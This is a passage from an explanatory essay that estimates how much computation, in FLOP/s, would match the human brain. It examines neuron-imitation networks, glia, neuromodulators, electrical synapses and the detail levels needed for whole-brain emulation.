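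The elevenfold cap holds only if the estimate counts synapses and subunits in the same way. In the example, the program processes all 1,000 inputs each time it updates the subunits, but the synapse baseline counts an input only when a spike arrives. If each of the 1,000 synapses receives one spike a second, the baseline averages one spike, and so one FLOP, per millisecond. If the voltages in the dendrites keep changing between spikes, so that the program has to update 100 subunits every millisecond, those updates would multiply the compute estimate by about 100, even at one FLOP each. Updating 1,000 subunits would multiply it by about 1,000.

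This is less alarming compared with the budget for firing decisions. If each subunit takes ten FLOPs per millisecond, 100 subunits would need 1,000, slightly less than one Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. Carlsmith's high figure of 1e17 FLOP/s could cover 100 subunits in every neuron in the brain, although 1,000 per neuron would take 1e18 FLOP/s.

Druckmann doubts that such arguments can settle the question. He regards modelling a neuron as a small network of subunits as a guess about how it responds to realistic inputs. A detailed biophysical model contains so many nonlinear equations that only a giant artificial network could reproduce its behaviour for some patterns of input. Nobody knows how often a living neuron receives such patterns, because experimenters can't reliably record what arrives across all its synapses. He told Open Philanthropy that an equivalent network with ten layers might be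 manageable but one with 500 would not be, and that the number of layers needed was unknown.

Yet he would be extremely surprised if a future working model of human intelligence contained much biophysical detail. He expects it to look more like a giant network of simple artificial neurons, because engineers can produce the necessary nonlinearities more efficiently in other ways. He objects that nobody has shown that a neuron model that needs little computation is enough, but he doesn't offer a higher estimate of his own.

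### An attempt to imitate one neuron

The main evidence for a much higher figure comes from a simulated rat neuron. Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate it, as Beniaguev (2023) describes in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*. Carlsmith used their 2020 preprint, and the journal *Neuron* published the paper in 2021.

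They started with a detailed model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat cortex. It reproduced the cell's branching shape and many of its ion channels, and it had 1,278 synaptic inputs. They fed it random spikes for more than 200 hours of simulated time. The artificial networks then had to predict, from the input spikes alone, the voltage in the cell body and whether the cell would spike in each millisecond.

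A thorough search of fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, did not produce a good fit. The first network to fit well was a temporal convolutional network, which slides learned filters along a record of recent inputs. It had seven layers of 128 channels each and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. It explained 94.6% of the variance in voltage. Its AUC for predicting spikes was 0.9911, which means that, given a random millisecond with a spike and another without, it would rate the first as more likely to contain a spike about 99% of the time.

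The team then removed the NMDA receptors from the model cell. Excitatory synapses in the cortex have AMPA receptors, which respond to neurotransmitter whatever the local voltage, and NMDA receptors, whose response also depends on the voltage. Activity at neighbouring synapses changes that voltage, so NMDA receptors make inputs interact. Their currents also last long enough to combine inputs over tens of milliseconds. With the NMDA receptors removed, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units and a 43-millisecond history did equally well, with an AUC of 0.9913.

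To check the pattern, Beniaguev and his colleagues trained 137 networks of different sizes and counted an AUC of 0.9910 as a good fit. When the cell had NMDA receptors, only networks of five to eight layers reached it. The cell became easier to imitate when the team confined its synapses to smaller parts of the dendritic tree. A single branch of another neuron, with nine synapses and NMDA receptors, needed only one layer of four units. So the difficulty comes from the combination of NMDA receptors and a large tree.

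Druckmann was also concerned that inputs in living brains may arrive close together in time and place, which triggers stronger nonlinear effects than the random inputs in such experiments do. The published results partly address this. The seven-layer network, trained only on random inputs, also predicted how the cell responded when the team clustered its inputs on parts of the dendritic tree or synchronised them. Deeper networks predicted responses to these unfamiliar patterns better, so a network that barely passes a test on random inputs may be too small.

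Carlsmith converted the seven-layer network into FLOP/s as follows:

1. The first layer needs 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels, or about 5.7 million multiplications per millisecond.
2. The other six need 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or about 3.4 million.
3. Rounded up, the total is 10 million multiplications per millisecond, each followed by an addition. That makes 2e10 FLOP/s for one neuron.
4. For 1e11 neurons, the total is 2e21 FLOP/s.

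This is 20,000 times his high figure for firing decisions. Even so, the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model it imitated. Carlsmith guesses, very loosely, that simulating every neuron with the detailed model would take 1e24 FLOP/s.

### Does a large imitation mean a large computation?

A system can take a lot of computation to predict without doing anything useful that requires that much computation. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do what a supercomputer does. The 2020 preprint proposed a better test, teaching a layer 5 neuron a task that its seven-layer artificial equivalent can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that one neuron could do this. A later chapter of Beniaguev's thesis starts on a simpler task, using the artificial network to work out where to place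 synapses so that the neuron signals when exactly one of two inputs is active.

The team's results show that the size of the network is a poor measure of the neuron's computation. Before they tried the rat cell, they used a network to imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. The network had only one hidden unit, but its input covered 80 milliseconds, so it had 8,000 weights to multiply every millisecond, which takes 16,000 FLOPs. The integrate-and-fire model needs 5 to 13 FLOPs per millisecond, plus at most 100 to add its inputs. For this neuron, whose requirements are known, counting the network's FLOPs overestimates the computation by more than a hundred times.

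Removing the cell's NMDA receptors reduced the network needed to imitate it from seven layers to one, but reduced the arithmetic by only about a quarter. By Carlsmith's method of counting, the one-layer network needs 1,278 × 43 × 128, or about 7 million, multiplications per millisecond, compared with about 9 million for the seven-layer network.

Both networks need so much computation largely because they reprocess their whole recent history every millisecond. A model that keeps a running memory can avoid this. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) introduces one, the ELM neuron, whose memory units each hold a value that gradually fades. It fits the same data with about 53,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), or about 8,000 in a version that first combines neighbouring synapses into branches. Both versions predict the voltage much better than the seven-layer network did. A standard recurrent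 network, the LSTM, needs 266,000 parameters.

If a program uses each parameter about once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, these figures translate roughly as follows:

| Imitation of the rat neuron | Parameters | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | about 9 million | 2e21 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5e19 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 1e19 |
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,000 | 1.6e18 |

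Choosing a better model therefore lowers the estimate by about three orders of magnitude. Beniaguev and his colleagues had anticipated such a reduction, and described the size of their network as an upper bound. The reduction also supports Amodei's argument, since the smallest model is the one that uses the structure of the dendritic tree.

The calculation also assumes that every neuron in the brain has the dendrites of a large cortical cell, although most neurons have far fewer synapses. If the branched ELM model were needed only for the 1.9e10 neurons that Lennie counted in the neocortex, they would take about 3e17 FLOP/s, only three times Carlsmith's high figure.

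Other assumptions could raise the figure again. The model cell has 1,278 inputs, whereas large cortical neurons can have 13,000 or more. The cerebellum's Purkinje cells have elaborate dendrites too. The detailed model may also leave out something important. Druckmann's main example is calcium, which moves around inside real neurons and affects some of their channels. Most such models treat it very simply.

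It is also unclear how accurate an imitation has to be. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues explained 94% of the variance in another detailed pyramidal cell model with two layers, and 82% with one. They weren't trying to predict the timing of each spike to the millisecond. Carlsmith guesses that the brain often, but not always, relies on the rate of spikes rather than their exact timing. The simplest ELM neuron, with one memory unit and 1,286 parameters, has an AUC of 0.9255 on the rat data. Nobody knows whether a brain made of such neurons would perform any worse.

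One way to test how much a neuron's complexity adds is to build networks from simpler and more complex neurons and compare their performance. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) provides a system for this, with layers of, for example, 1,024 ELM neurons. Such experiments are more directly relevant to matching the brain's task performance than imitating a single cell is, because they test how the extra complexity affects what a network can do.

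### Are human neurons more complex?

Human neurons have larger dendrites than rodent ones. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* cites an average total dendritic length of 11.6 millimetres for pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 of the human cortex, and 5.5 millimetres for the same kind of cell in rodents. *Of mice and men* found that human pyramidal cells in these layers form more complex networks than those of mice, even though they are more thinly spread. It attributes the greater complexity to the shape of their dendrites.

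In July 2026, Segev, London and colleagues published a comparison of human and rat neurons in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Human brain cells may be far more powerful computers than scientists thought*, they made detailed models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells and trained an artificial network of fixed size to imitate each one. Their complexity index, which rises as the network's predictions get worse, averaged 0.3803 for the human cells and 0.2244 for the rat cells. Of 58 measurements of a cell's shape, the total area of its dendrites was the best single predictor of the index.

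Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) reported that human neurons can do more complex computations than those of "other mammals", but the 24 cells came only from humans and rats. On the index used to compare them, the human average is 1.7 times the rat average. This ratio can't be converted directly into FLOP/s, because the index measures how badly one network performs, not how much larger a network would have to be to do well. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares networks of several depths, all 128 units wide, and finds that each predicts the human cell less accurately than the rat cell. It attributes the difference to the human cell's larger dendritic area and to NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage.

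An older index would be easier to use in a FLOP/s estimate. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* measures a neuron's complexity by the largest number of NMDA spikes (local spikes that NMDA receptors produce) that can occur in its dendrites at once without affecting one another. This number is a minimum for the neuron's independent subunits, and a modeller could use it directly in Amodei's calculation. If the spikes don't have to be simultaneous, the number rises to roughly the number of branches.

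For now, dendritic length is the simplest guide to how much more computation a human neuron needs than a rodent one. If computation is proportional to dendritic length, a human neuron needs about twice as much. That difference is small compared with the thousandfold difference in computation between two models of the same rat cell.

### If the brain tunes its ion channels

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording* (2019), Kording thinks the brain tunes its ion channels as well as its synapses. To improve a synapse, the brain has to work out how it contributes to the neuron's firing. Kording thinks the signal for doing this could also be used to adjust each ion channel with no extra work, so he expects the brain to use it for both. There are many more channels than synapses, and the channels determine how the synapses' effects combine.

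This has some experimental support. In 2008, Losonczy and colleagues activated synapses on a branch while making the cell body spike, and found that potassium channels in that branch changed in a fairly predictable way. Beniaguev thinks it quite likely that all ion channels adjust to local activity, by a rule nobody yet knows. Better evidence will be hard to get. Druckmann notes that a neuron may have a few dozen of the 200 to 300 known types of channel, and that experimenters can't work out from its spikes how those channels are distributed.

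Kording suspects that a model of neuron firing would have to divide each neuron into hundreds or perhaps thousands of pieces, each about ten microns long. An average human pyramidal cell has 11.6 millimetres of dendrite, which would make 1,160 pieces. If each piece took as much computation as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, 1e11 such cells would need about 1.4e20 FLOP/s, or 2.6e19 FLOP/s if only the neocortex needed this much detail.

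Kording's high estimate was also 1e20 operations per second, but he got it by multiplying 1e15 for the synapses by 1e5, on the assumption that each neuron might be equivalent to a three-layer network that trains itself internally. Eric Jonas, who worked with him on the microprocessor experiment, estimated that active dendrites add one to five orders of magnitude over a neuron that simply adds its inputs. Kording's factor is at the top of that range and Amodei's cap is near the bottom, but neither figure comes from a measurement.

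Tuned channels would not necessarily increase the FLOPs needed to run a neuron. The branched ELM neuron imitates a cell with one fixed set of channels, and a cell with different channels might need only different values for the same 8,000 parameters. The computer would then have to store separate values for each neuron, or 8e14 numbers for 1e11 neurons, which is about as many as the brain has synapses. It would also need some computation to adjust those values.

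## Glia, neuromodulators and other signals the count leaves out

The budgets so far cover synapses, firing decisions and learning. Brains also send signals in other ways: through chemicals that drift between cells, glia, direct electrical connections, electric fields and possibly even blood flow. How much any of these adds to an estimate depends on where it enters the calculation:

FLOP/s = (synaptic events per second × FLOPs per event) + everything else

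Processes that run alongside the synapses add a term to "everything else", while those that make each synaptic event more complicated raise the FLOPs per event, which multiplies the main part of the total.

Added terms have to be numerous or very large to matter. If the baseline is 1e14 FLOP/s, one extra process that takes as much computation as the baseline brings the total to 2e14. It takes nine such processes to reach 1e15, one order of magnitude higher, and 99 to reach 1e16. Carlsmith considers six kinds of extra signal, so even if each took as much computation as the baseline, the total would rise only sevenfold. Multipliers raise the total much faster, since two complications that each multiply the computation per synaptic event by ten raise it a hundredfold.

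Marblestone told Open Philanthropy that such multipliers might arise because the effect of a spike could depend on which neuromodulators (chemicals that regulate whole groups of cells) are present, on recent spikes at the same synapse and on the concentrations of various ions. A synapse might therefore have dozens of internal states. His best guess was 10 to 100 FLOPs per event. He thought thousands would be very strange, because a synapse has room for only a limited number of mechanisms and each of them is noisy.

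### Importance and computing cost

A signal can be essential to the brain and still add almost nothing to a FLOP/s estimate. For example, astrocytes, the star-shaped glia that wrap around synapses and blood vessels, release lactate to support neurons while the hippocampus forms memories, according to *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior*. Memory formation might fail without this support, but a computer has its own power supply and doesn't need to simulate the lactate.

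Different neuromodulators put the crab's stomach circuit into different states, and Marblestone pointed out that the circuit's fast computation within any one state is fairly easy to understand. A program could store a set of parameters for each state and switch sets when a neuromodulator arrives. This would take more memory but hardly any more operations per second.

Carlsmith therefore asks whether each mechanism would noticeably increase a budget that already covers ordinary signalling and learning. He compares the mechanisms with ordinary signalling on four tests:

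- **Speed:** slower parts usually do less computation per second.
- **Spatial precision:** a signal that reaches a whole group of cells carries less information than separate messages to each cell.
- **Frequency:** rarer signals need fewer calculations.
- **Task relevance:** an effect that researchers can produce in a dish may not occur in a living brain, or may not matter there.

| Signal | Speed | Precision | Frequency or number | Evidence of task relevance |
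|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropeptides and other diffusing chemicals | Often hundreds of milliseconds to minutes | Mostly groups of cells | Very common, but some releases take hundreds of spikes | Strong |
| Glia | About 120 milliseconds to tens of seconds | Down to single synapses | About one per neuron | Moderate |
| Electrical synapses | Under a millisecond | Two specific cells | Probably much rarer than chemical synapses | Some |
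| Electric-field effects | Unclear | Groups of cells | Unclear | Weak |
| Graded axon signals | 15 milliseconds to minutes | Single axons and synapses | Unclear | Some, in certain cells and species |
| Blood flow | Hundreds of milliseconds | Columns of cells | Unclear | Weak |

None of these tests is conclusive. A slow process might involve so many interacting variables that it still takes a lot of computation. Eve Marder also warned that neuroscientists separate fast processes from slow ones partly for convenience in experiments and simulations, even though the two interact in the brain.

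### Chemicals that spread

Neuropeptides are relatively large molecules that neurons release into the fluid between cells. Neurons also produce nitric oxide, carbon monoxide and fatty molecules called endocannabinoids, all of which pass straight through cell membranes. These chemicals can change how single neurons and whole circuits respond to their inputs, so they almost certainly affect what the brain can do.

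Neuropeptides score poorly on the other three tests. A neuropeptide may drift hundreds of micrometres before it reaches a receptor, while the gap across a synapse is about 20 nanometres. Nearly all neuropeptides act through slow receptors. Leng and Ludwig estimated in a 2008 paper, which Carlsmith cites, that a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one vesicle of peptide. A cell that makes the peptide oxytocin releases about one vesicle every few seconds.

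If every neuron released a vesicle every three seconds, the brain would release about 3e10 vesicles a second. A program could then use 300 FLOPs per vesicle before doubling the low end of the baseline, or 30,000 before doubling the high end.

In *Open Philanthropy's A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador, September 12, 2019*, Zador argued that global signals like these may be very important to how a model works without adding much to its computation. A signal that many cells share takes less information to specify, almost by definition. Carlsmith adds that the learning budget may already cover part of what neuromodulators do, because many of them help control changes in synapses.

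Marblestone worried about the number of different peptides. In 2019, Smith and colleagues found genetic evidence for dozens of distinct peptide networks in the cortex. Marblestone thought it hard to rule out that their many combinations require a lot of computation, even if each peptide acts slowly.

The computing power needed to track chemical signals depends heavily on spatial precision, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a program tracks 100 chemicals and uses ten FLOPs on each, ten times a second. If groups of 1,000 neurons share the same concentrations, this takes 1e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain, which is negligible. Tracking separate concentrations for each neuron takes 1e15 FLOP/s, equal to the top of the baseline, and doing so for each of 1e14 synapses takes 1e18, ten times Carlsmith's high figure. The evidence that peptides mostly act on groups of cells supports the lower figures,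 but some of the other chemicals may act more precisely.

### How much glia could add

Neuroscientists long believed that the brain had about ten glia for every neuron, but better counts put the ratio at roughly 1:1. If a glial cell took as much computation to model as a neuron, including glia would multiply a neuron-only estimate by eleven under the old ratio and by two under the new one. In the cerebral cortex, where Carlsmith gives a ratio of about 3:1, the factor would be four.

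Even a factor of two may be too large an allowance for glia. Astrocytes have the best evidence of a role in information processing, and they make up only about 20% to 40% of glia. If astrocytes were the only glia that added computation, and each added as much as a neuron, the total would rise by 20% to 40%.

Kording also told Open Philanthropy that including glia would change the estimate by a factor of two. He thought this made no practical difference because estimates of the brain's computing power are probably already wrong by many orders of magnitude. His own ways of estimating it differed by about ten. Zador thought glia were unlikely to be important to computing at all. Marblestone disagreed, but saw no evidence that including them would change the estimate by orders of magnitude.

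Glia's energy use suggests that they play an even smaller role. Zhu and colleagues estimated in 2012 that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. AI Impacts has argued that if glia did most of the brain's processing on so little energy, brains would benefit from having many more of them. However, the 3% figure is uncertain. It implies that neurons use 96% of the energy in the cortex's grey matter, while Lennie's budget assigns 10% of the neocortex's energy just to keeping glia at their resting voltage. As with learning, low energy use also doesn't guarantee that simulating glia would take little computing power.

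The better argument for a large allowance is that each astrocyte touches so many synapses. Oberheim and colleagues estimated in 2006 that one human astrocyte supports and modulates roughly two million synapses. They also found that human astrocytes are about three times as wide as those of rodents and have ten times as many main branches.

Two million synapses per astrocyte can't be typical of the whole brain, though. If 20% to 40% of some 85 billion glia are astrocytes, there are 17 to 34 billion of them. Neighbouring astrocytes occupy separate territories, so each synapse should belong to about one astrocyte. Dividing 1e14 to 1e15 synapses among them gives an average of only about 3,000 to 60,000 each. The higher figure may hold for large cells in the densest tissue, but a modeller who applied it to all astrocytes would count each synapse dozens of times or more.

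Astrocytes signal more slowly than synapses, but simulating them could still require more updates. Some astrocytes show a local rise in calcium about 120 milliseconds after neurons become active, and single synaptic events can trigger such rises. Responses across the whole cell can take tens of seconds. A synapse acts within milliseconds, but the average synapse in the baseline receives a spike only every one to ten seconds. A program that updated an astrocyte variable at every synapse every 120 milliseconds would therefore perform about 8 to 80 times as many updates as there are synaptic events.

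As with learning rules, a simulation might be able to delay updates to its astrocyte variables until the next spike, unless those variables keep interacting with each other between spikes.

### What the newer astrocyte experiments measured

Much of the recent evidence comes from larval zebrafish, which are small and transparent enough for researchers to watch activity throughout the brain. In 2019, Mu and colleagues recorded calcium signals in neurons and glia while fish tried to swim without moving forward. They concluded that the glia accumulate evidence that swimming is futile and then make the fish stop.

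Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, worked out how the glia do this. They held each fish in gel with its tail free and projected moving stripes below it. When the fish swam, the stripes normally moved as they would if it were travelling forward. When the researchers stopped the stripes from responding to its swimming, the fish struggled harder, then stopped swimming for tens of seconds.

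Both reactions begin with neurons that release the neuromodulator norepinephrine. It quickly increases the fish's effort and more slowly raises calcium in the astroglia (the fish's equivalent of astrocytes). The astroglia then release ATP as a signal. Enzymes outside the cells convert the ATP to adenosine, which activates neurons that suppress swimming. When Chen and colleagues blocked the receptors through which astroglia respond to norepinephrine, the fish still struggled but were much less likely to give up. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, also made them give up less.

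This is strong evidence that glia matter to behaviour, at least in fish. But it gives little reason to raise the computing estimate much, because the signal is slow and spreads widely, and the astroglia respond largely in unison. A program could track four variables for every astrocyte in a human brain (norepinephrine, calcium, ATP and adenosine) and update each one ten times a second, using ten FLOPs per update. For 34 billion astrocytes, this would take about 1.4e13 FLOP/s, close to the low end of the baseline and about 1% of its high end. Chen and colleagues suggest that different brain regions could adjust each chemical step separately, which would require more parameters but not necessarily more updates.

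*Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a companion study in mice, tested whether norepinephrine acts on synapses directly. The experiments used slices of the hippocampus, where norepinephrine makes synapses less likely to release neurotransmitter. This effect disappeared when the researchers deleted one type of norepinephrine receptor from astrocytes, but not when they deleted it from neurons. When they used light to make nerve fibres release norepinephrine, the synapses weakened within 20 seconds and recovered within two minutes of the light going off.

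This result changes our account of which cells relay the signal, but a model that included norepinephrine's effect on synapses already had to represent the weakening. Because the effect alters each synaptic event, it belongs with the multipliers, though as a small one. A program could multiply the synaptic weight by a shared factor that varies with adenosine. That takes one extra FLOP per event, which doubles the total for a synapse modeled with one FLOP but adds only about 2% to Sarpeshkar's figure of 41 FLOPs.

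*A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* describes a related circuit that changes a fish's brain state when oxygen is low. Destroying one cluster of norepinephrine neurons almost completely removed the effect of low oxygen on fast activity in neurons and astroglia. The effect is brain-wide, but if it depends on one cluster, simulating it probably doesn't require a separate calculation for every cell.

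These experiments are less informative about local signals. *Potential and Realized Impact of Astroglia Ca2+ Dynamics on Circuit Function* notes that astroglia have many other receptors, most of which probably contribute to small, localised calcium signals. It is unclear whether those receptors also influence the cell-wide responses. If the local signals carry separate information about each synapse, the case for treating glia as a broadcast system that needs little computation will be much weaker.

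### Could astrocytes store memories?

*Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (2023), by Leo Kozachkov, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Dmitry Krotov, presents a mathematical model in which astrocytes have a more demanding role. Together with neurons, they form an associative memory, a system that can recover a whole stored pattern from part of it. The model can show what astrocytes might contribute, but experiments are needed to find out whether real astrocytes work this way.

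The computing cost of such a role would depend on how synapses influence each other through an astrocyte. The calculations below use 3,000 to 60,000 synapses per astrocyte and one or two FLOPs per update:

| What the program updates | How often | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| One shared pool in each astrocyte, which each synapse adds to and reads from | Once a second | 2e14 to 2e15 |
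| One separate variable at each synapse | Every 120 milliseconds | 8e14 to 8e15 |
| A separate influence of each synapse on every other synapse in its astrocyte | Once a second | 3e17 to 6e19 |

Only the last arrangement exceeds Carlsmith's high figure of 1e17, despite its slow updates, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of synapses. This is the best anatomical argument for a large glia allowance. But an astrocyte with 60,000 synapses would have to keep billions of influences separate. If calcium mixes as it spreads through the cell, the shared pool is a better approximation.

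### The exception: electrical synapses

Some neurons connect directly through channels called gap junctions, which let charged atoms flow from one cell into the other. These electrical synapses pass signals in a fraction of a millisecond, often in both directions. They also transmit voltage changes too small to cause a spike, so a program has to update them even when neither neuron spikes. Chris Eliasmith suggested to Carlsmith that a model could treat a gap junction as a connection that updates at every time step.

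With time steps of one millisecond, a gap junction (an electrical synapse) needs 1,000 updates a second, while a chemical synapse that receives one spike a second needs one. Gap junctions would therefore have to be about 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses to avoid dominating the calculation, or 10,000 times rarer if the average chemical synapse receives a spike only every ten seconds. For 1e14 to 1e15 chemical synapses and one spike a second, the limit is 1e11 to 1e12 gap junctions, or roughly one to ten per neuron.

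Carlsmith cites textbooks that call electrical synapses much less common than chemical ones, but he gives no count, so we can't tell from his figures whether they fall below this limit. The computing power they require could easily exceed the baseline and still be well below his upper figure. If the average neuron has ten of these connections, each shared by two neurons, the brain has 5e11 gap junctions. At each time step, a simple model takes about four FLOPs per junction to find the difference between the two voltages, multiply it by the junction's conductance and adjust both cells. The total is 2e15 FLOP/s, which is twice the top of the baseline but only 2% of 1e17. To reach 1e17, the average neuron would need about 500 connections.

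There are also reasons to think gap junctions would add little computation, or even reduce it. Pearlmutter thought they would be easy to model because their current is roughly proportional to the voltage difference and arrives without delay. Marblestone noted that some coupling is so fast that modellers treat the connected cells as one neuron, which reduces the computation. Many researchers think gap junctions mainly synchronise groups of cells, but they can also have more specific functions. In the mouse retina, a network of electrically connected neurons registers the leading edge of a moving object at a nearly constant position, whatever the object's speed. Stephen Larson, who has worked on simulating the *C. elegans* worm, thought gap junctions could also produce complicated, nearly chaotic activity that takes more computation to reproduce.

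The baseline also leaves out graded axon signals. It treats a spike as all or nothing, but the height and duration of a spike can vary, and so can the voltage in the axon before it arrives. Both can change how much neurotransmitter a synapse releases. If this only changes the strength of each synaptic event, a program can include it with one more multiplication per event. But some neurons in early sensory systems release neurotransmitter continuously, in amounts that follow their voltage. If 1% of the brain's synapses worked this way and each took one FLOP per millisecond, they would need 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s, 10 to 100 times the baseline.

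That 1% is an illustration, because Carlsmith found it unclear how many neurons can send such signals. Voltage changes fade as they travel along an axon, so they can influence its endings only over a limited distance. Some effects also appear only after sustained stimulation, and much of the evidence comes from tissue in a dish. Carlsmith says he doesn't feel well informed about this mechanism.

### Electric fields and blood flow

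Active neurons create weak electric fields that can influence their neighbours. In 2019, Chiang and colleagues cut a piece of hippocampus in two and found that a slow wave of activity could still cross the cut, although no synapses or gap junctions connected the halves. In other experiments, such fields shifted the timing of spikes while changing a cell's voltage by less than half a millivolt. A resting neuron needs a change of about 15 millivolts to fire, and in a living brain the constant arrival of other signals may mask such a small effect.

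It is still unclear whether these fields do anything useful in a healthy brain. Zador thought this unlikely, and added that even if they did, they would be another global signal that takes little computation. Marblestone asked whether fields could support as many different combinations of signals as synapses can. Sandberg and Bostrom warned in their 2008 roadmap that if the fields mattered, an emulation might have to divide the space around the cells into small elements and calculate the field in each one. A system that only has to match the brain's task performance could probably use a much rougher summary of the fields.

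Blood flow is the easiest of the six signals to rule out as a large addition to the computing estimate. It follows neural activity, a link that functional MRI relies on. Christopher Moore and Rosa Cao proposed in 2008 that it might also influence neurons, for example by carrying nitric oxide or by slightly changing their temperature. Most experts regard it as a by-product of neural activity. Even if Moore and Cao are right, the effect is no more spatially precise than a column of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 neurons. The neocortex has about 2e10 neurons, so it would contain at most 2e7 columns. Updating each column ten times a second, at 1,000 FLOPs per update, would take only 2e11 FLOP/s, or 2% of the lowest baseline.

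### Why Carlsmith adds nothing

Carlsmith concludes that these mechanisms, and any still undiscovered, are unlikely to increase his range substantially. He names neuromodulators and glia as the most prominent candidates for proving him wrong, and is least sure of his arguments about gap junctions and graded axon signals. The arithmetic supports his conclusion at the upper end of the range, where only mechanisms with separate, frequently updated variables for huge numbers of synapses or pairs of synapses would make much difference. His conclusion is shakier at the lower end, because an estimate of 1e13 FLOP/s is too low to cover even ten gap junctions per neuron unless a program can simplify them.

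His main reason is that computational neuroscientists generally treat these signals as secondary, though he acknowledges that this attitude may reflect outdated assumptions or limited experimental tools. The history of norepinephrine gives that concern some support. Researchers long assumed that it weakened synapses by acting on neurons, partly because, according to Lefton and colleagues, they lacked tools for removing a receptor from one type of cell at a time. Correcting the mistake gave astrocytes a much more important role, but it would have changed a FLOP/s estimate very little.

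## Finer time steps and finer detail, and the energy limit on both

The synapse baseline counts a FLOP only when a spike arrives. A program that updates every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived, starts from a much higher figure. With a time step of one millisecond and one FLOP per update, the totals are:

- 1e14 synapses × 1,000 time steps per second × 1 FLOP = 1e17 FLOP/s
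- 1e15 synapses × 1,000 time steps per second × 1 FLOP = 1e18 FLOP/s

These totals are 1,000 to 10,000 times the baseline, depending on whether each synapse receives a spike every second or every ten seconds. They include no safety margin, and a margin of 100 times would raise them to between 1e19 and 1e20. Carlsmith puts this first in his list of ways his range could be too low, and admits that his decision to count spikes "is doing a lot of work".

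Modeling finer detail can raise an estimate further. Published figures for simulating a human brain run from 1e15 FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 1e43 FLOP/s for a model of single molecules. The limit method, which starts from the brain's energy supply, is one way to judge how much of that detail could matter for matching the brain's performance on tasks.

### Does an idle synapse need computing?

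In Sarpeshkar's account of the synapse, the conductance changes for about 20 milliseconds after each spike. If a synapse receives one spike a second, a program with millisecond time steps has nothing to update there in 980 of every 1,000 steps. At one spike every ten seconds, 99.8% of the steps are idle. Performing two FLOPs per synapse at every step would take between 2e17 and 2e18 FLOP/s, while performing them only when the conductance is changing would take between 4e14 and 4e16 FLOP/s.

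If chemicals in the synapse keep interacting between spikes, a program can't skip the idle steps so easily, but it can still match its time step to how fast the chemicals change. A variable that takes seconds to change might need ten updates a second. At one FLOP per update, tracking one such variable in every synapse would take 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Thirty per synapse, the number Kaplanis and colleagues added to their artificial agents, would take 3e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. The estimate would go far beyond 1e18 FLOP/s only if each synapse needed several variables that change within milliseconds and constantly affect one another, or if the whole brain needed much shorter time steps.

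Some neurons rely on very precise timing. Cells in the owl's auditory system respond to differences of less than 10 microseconds between a sound's arrival at the two ears. Updating every human synapse every 10 microseconds would take 1e19 to 1e20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith suggests that such cells may be rare, or may achieve their precision by combining many less precise inputs. An event-driven program can also store each spike's exact arrival time as a number, so finer timing at the synapse doesn't necessarily require more updates.

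Brain modellers use both methods. In 2009 Ananthanarayanan and colleagues simulated a cortex, updating neurons every millisecond but synapses only when spikes arrived. They still estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 1e18 FLOP/s, so counting events doesn't guarantee a low estimate. An article from the same year credits one of them, Dharmendra Modha, with a figure of 4e16 operations per second for a computer comparable to the brain.

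Ordinary chips also make it hard to save arithmetic when synapses are idle. The chip company Cerebras, which Carlsmith cites, reports that often between half and nearly all of the numbers AI systems multiply are zeros, and that standard hardware multiplies them anyway. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem. It doesn't change how much arithmetic the brain's tasks require, but a real machine might have to do much more than he estimates.

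### A ladder of detail

The best-known estimates for different levels of detail come from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*. The plan they examine is to scan a particular brain, build a software model from the scan and run it. They list eleven levels, adapted from a scheme by the neuroscientist John Fiala, and estimate the processing required for eight of them:

| Level | What the program updates | FLOPs per update | Time steps per second | FLOP/s |
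|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | 1e13 connections between groups of neurons | 1 | 100 | 1e15 |
| 4. Spiking network | 1e15 connections between single neurons | 10 | 1,000 | 1e18 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 1e15 compartments, with ten variables each | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e22 |
| 6. Metabolome | 100 chemicals in each of 1e16 compartments | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e25 |
| 7. Proteome | 1,000 proteins and other chemicals in each compartment | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e26 |
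| 8. States of protein complexes | Ten states for each protein | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e27 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 100 states or locations for each protein or chemical | 1,000 | 1e6 | 1e30 |
| 10. Single molecules | 1e25 molecules | 1,000 | 1e15 | 1e43 |

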